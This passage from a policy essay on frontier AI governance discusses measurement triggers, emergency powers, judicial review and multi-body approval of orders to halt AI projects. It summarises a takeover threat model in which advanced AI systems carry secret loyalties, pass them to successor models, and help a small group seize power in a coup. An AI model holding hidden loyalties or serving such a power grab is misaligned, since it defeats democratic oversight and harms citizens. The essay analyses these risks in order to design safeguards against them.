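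Measurements can also come too late. Suppose assessors use a company's average pace over the past 12 months, and its pace suddenly triples. The average reaches twice the old pace only after six months. If the pace only doubles, the average takes a full year to reach that level.

A shorter period would catch the change sooner but produce more false alarms. If the benchmark scores are evenly spaced and equally noisy, cutting the period from 12 months to three makes the estimated trend about eight times as uncertain. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while undetected problems let harm build up.

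Even a clear measurement doesn't guarantee action. In the 1990s, largely because Germany insisted, European Union countries agreed to keep budget deficits below 3% of GDP and created a procedure for penalties. By November 2003 both France and Germany were over the limit. Nobody seriously disputed the figures, but the other finance ministers failed to back the next steps towards penalties and put the procedure on hold.

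Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause lasted less than three years. Some commitments also include exceptions. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. This clause protects a careful company from losing to a careless one, but if every company adopted it, the least careful developer could free all the others to lower their safeguards.

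### Emergencies that do not end

Emergency powers raise the opposite worry, that a government will keep using them after the danger has passed. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them with a notice. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such votes invalid, so Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the House could not override him. Gridlock in Congress could therefore make an emergency power over AI hard to take back, just as it makes AI laws hard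 to pass.

South Korea has a better rule, which requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the single-chamber National Assembly votes to end it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but 190 of its 300 members got into the chamber and voted unanimously at about 1 a.m. to end it. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn, as the constitution required.

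An AI law could go further and make every emergency order lapse unless legislators voted to extend it. A divided Congress would probably let some justified restrictions end too early. Without such a rule, though, gridlock could keep bad orders in force, so lawmakers have to choose which mistake they would rather risk.

### Could the power to stop AI become the danger?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for very strong institutions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If, for example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, someone among billions of people would do it, and ordinary policing would come too late.

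Bostrom hypothesises that technology will eventually reach a point where civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has much better ways to prevent individual crimes and solve global problems. In his extreme example of such prevention, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. Bostrom recognises that this system could help a tyranny entrench itself, but argues that in some circumstances going without it would be worse.

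Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, economists who study how political institutions develop, give reasons to fear this remedy in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a society strong enough to control it. People live under warlords or oppressive customs if the state is too weak, and under despots if society is too weak. The narrow corridor lies between these conditions, and in it state and society each grow stronger in response to the other.

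Their theory allows for a capable state. A larger AI testing institute could fit well inside the corridor if journalists, courts and opposition parties could find out what it did. Universal surveillance would fall outside, because citizens who wanted to resist the state would have no private way to organise. The theory is less useful to a government trying to judge how close it is to the edge, since historians usually work that out afterwards.

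Bostrom's argument is strongest when a single failure would be fatal. Acemoglu and Robinson describe societies that improve by making mistakes, protesting and trying again, which requires that people survive the mistakes and have time to correct them. Self-improving AI falls somewhere between these cases, because people might or might not be able to repair the damage from a flawed model.

Governments can now limit frontier AI research without watching everyone, because only a few companies with huge data centres can do it. This may not last. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 410 in five years and fewer than two in ten. The trend may not continue that long, and defences may improve too. But limited controls on a few companies are much easier to reconcile with liberty than controls on everyone who owns a computer. A government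 that uses the early years well might avoid the choice Bostrom fears.

Concentrated control is also dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Past leaders needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. South Korea's Constitutional Court found that the reluctance of soldiers and police had helped the National Assembly vote to lift martial law in 2024. A leader who could replace such people with obedient AI systems would need far less support.

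Davidson and colleagues worry about three situations: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties built into them, and a small group with sole access to the most powerful models. Automated research makes secret loyalties a more serious problem, because a model that has one could pass it on to its successors.

The third situation would arise if a national agency could stop every private AI project while the government continued its own. It could also arise if everything were left to the companies. Fist and colleagues mention the Dutch East India Company, which won a monopoly on nutmeg in the 17th century by killing, enslaving or driving out most of the people of the Banda Islands. The objection to a powerful AI regulator is therefore a much stronger argument for limiting its powers than for having no regulator.

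### What safeguards cost in time

An expiry date doesn't slow the initial response to an emergency, when speed matters most. But legislators later have to spend time on renewal, and a company may wait for a short restriction to end. Expiry dates also don't always stop temporary powers from becoming permanent. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. By the time it ended two years later, a new law had made several of the emergency powers permanent. In the United States, however, the expiry of some surveillance powers in June 2015 forced Congress to reconsider them, and Congress ended the government's bulk collection of phone records.

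Courts are slower, but they can review an order after it takes effect. American law allows the attorney general to begin some national security surveillance at once, but the government must then apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would have put the June export-control order before a judge while Anthropic's models were still offline.

The judges would need independent technical advice and arguments from both sides. The surveillance court usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications, although it made the government change many others.

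Dividing control among several bodies makes abuse harder, but it can also block a justified order. Suppose an agency, a court and a committee of legislators each have a 90% chance of approving a justified order in time and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one. If they decide independently, the chance of either order going through depends heavily on how many of them must agree.

| Who must approve | Justified order passes | Abusive order passes |
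|---|---|---|
| One body | 90% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 2.8% |
| All three | 73% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from any two of the three bodies is better in both respects than relying on one. It is also faster than requiring all three. If the bodies need two hours, a day and ten days, two approvals take a day and three take ten days. The advantage over a single body disappears if the three are not independent, either because one party controls them all or they all take advice from the same AI model.

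The same principle can apply inside companies and ministries. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person control the most capable systems, that several teams have access to them, and that independent experts check them for secret loyalties. These checks would slow urgent work a little, and giving more people access would increase the risk of leaks.

Public reporting lets voters and journalists notice abuse that officials have missed or tolerated. But it takes staff time during a crisis, and it can reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it or give a rival useful research. Publishing some details later can reduce these problems. The US Federal Reserve, for example, has up to a year after an emergency lending programme ends to publish the borrowers' names. An AI agency that stopped a project could immediately announce the order, the power it had used and the expiry date, then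 release the technical evidence once the weakness was fixed.
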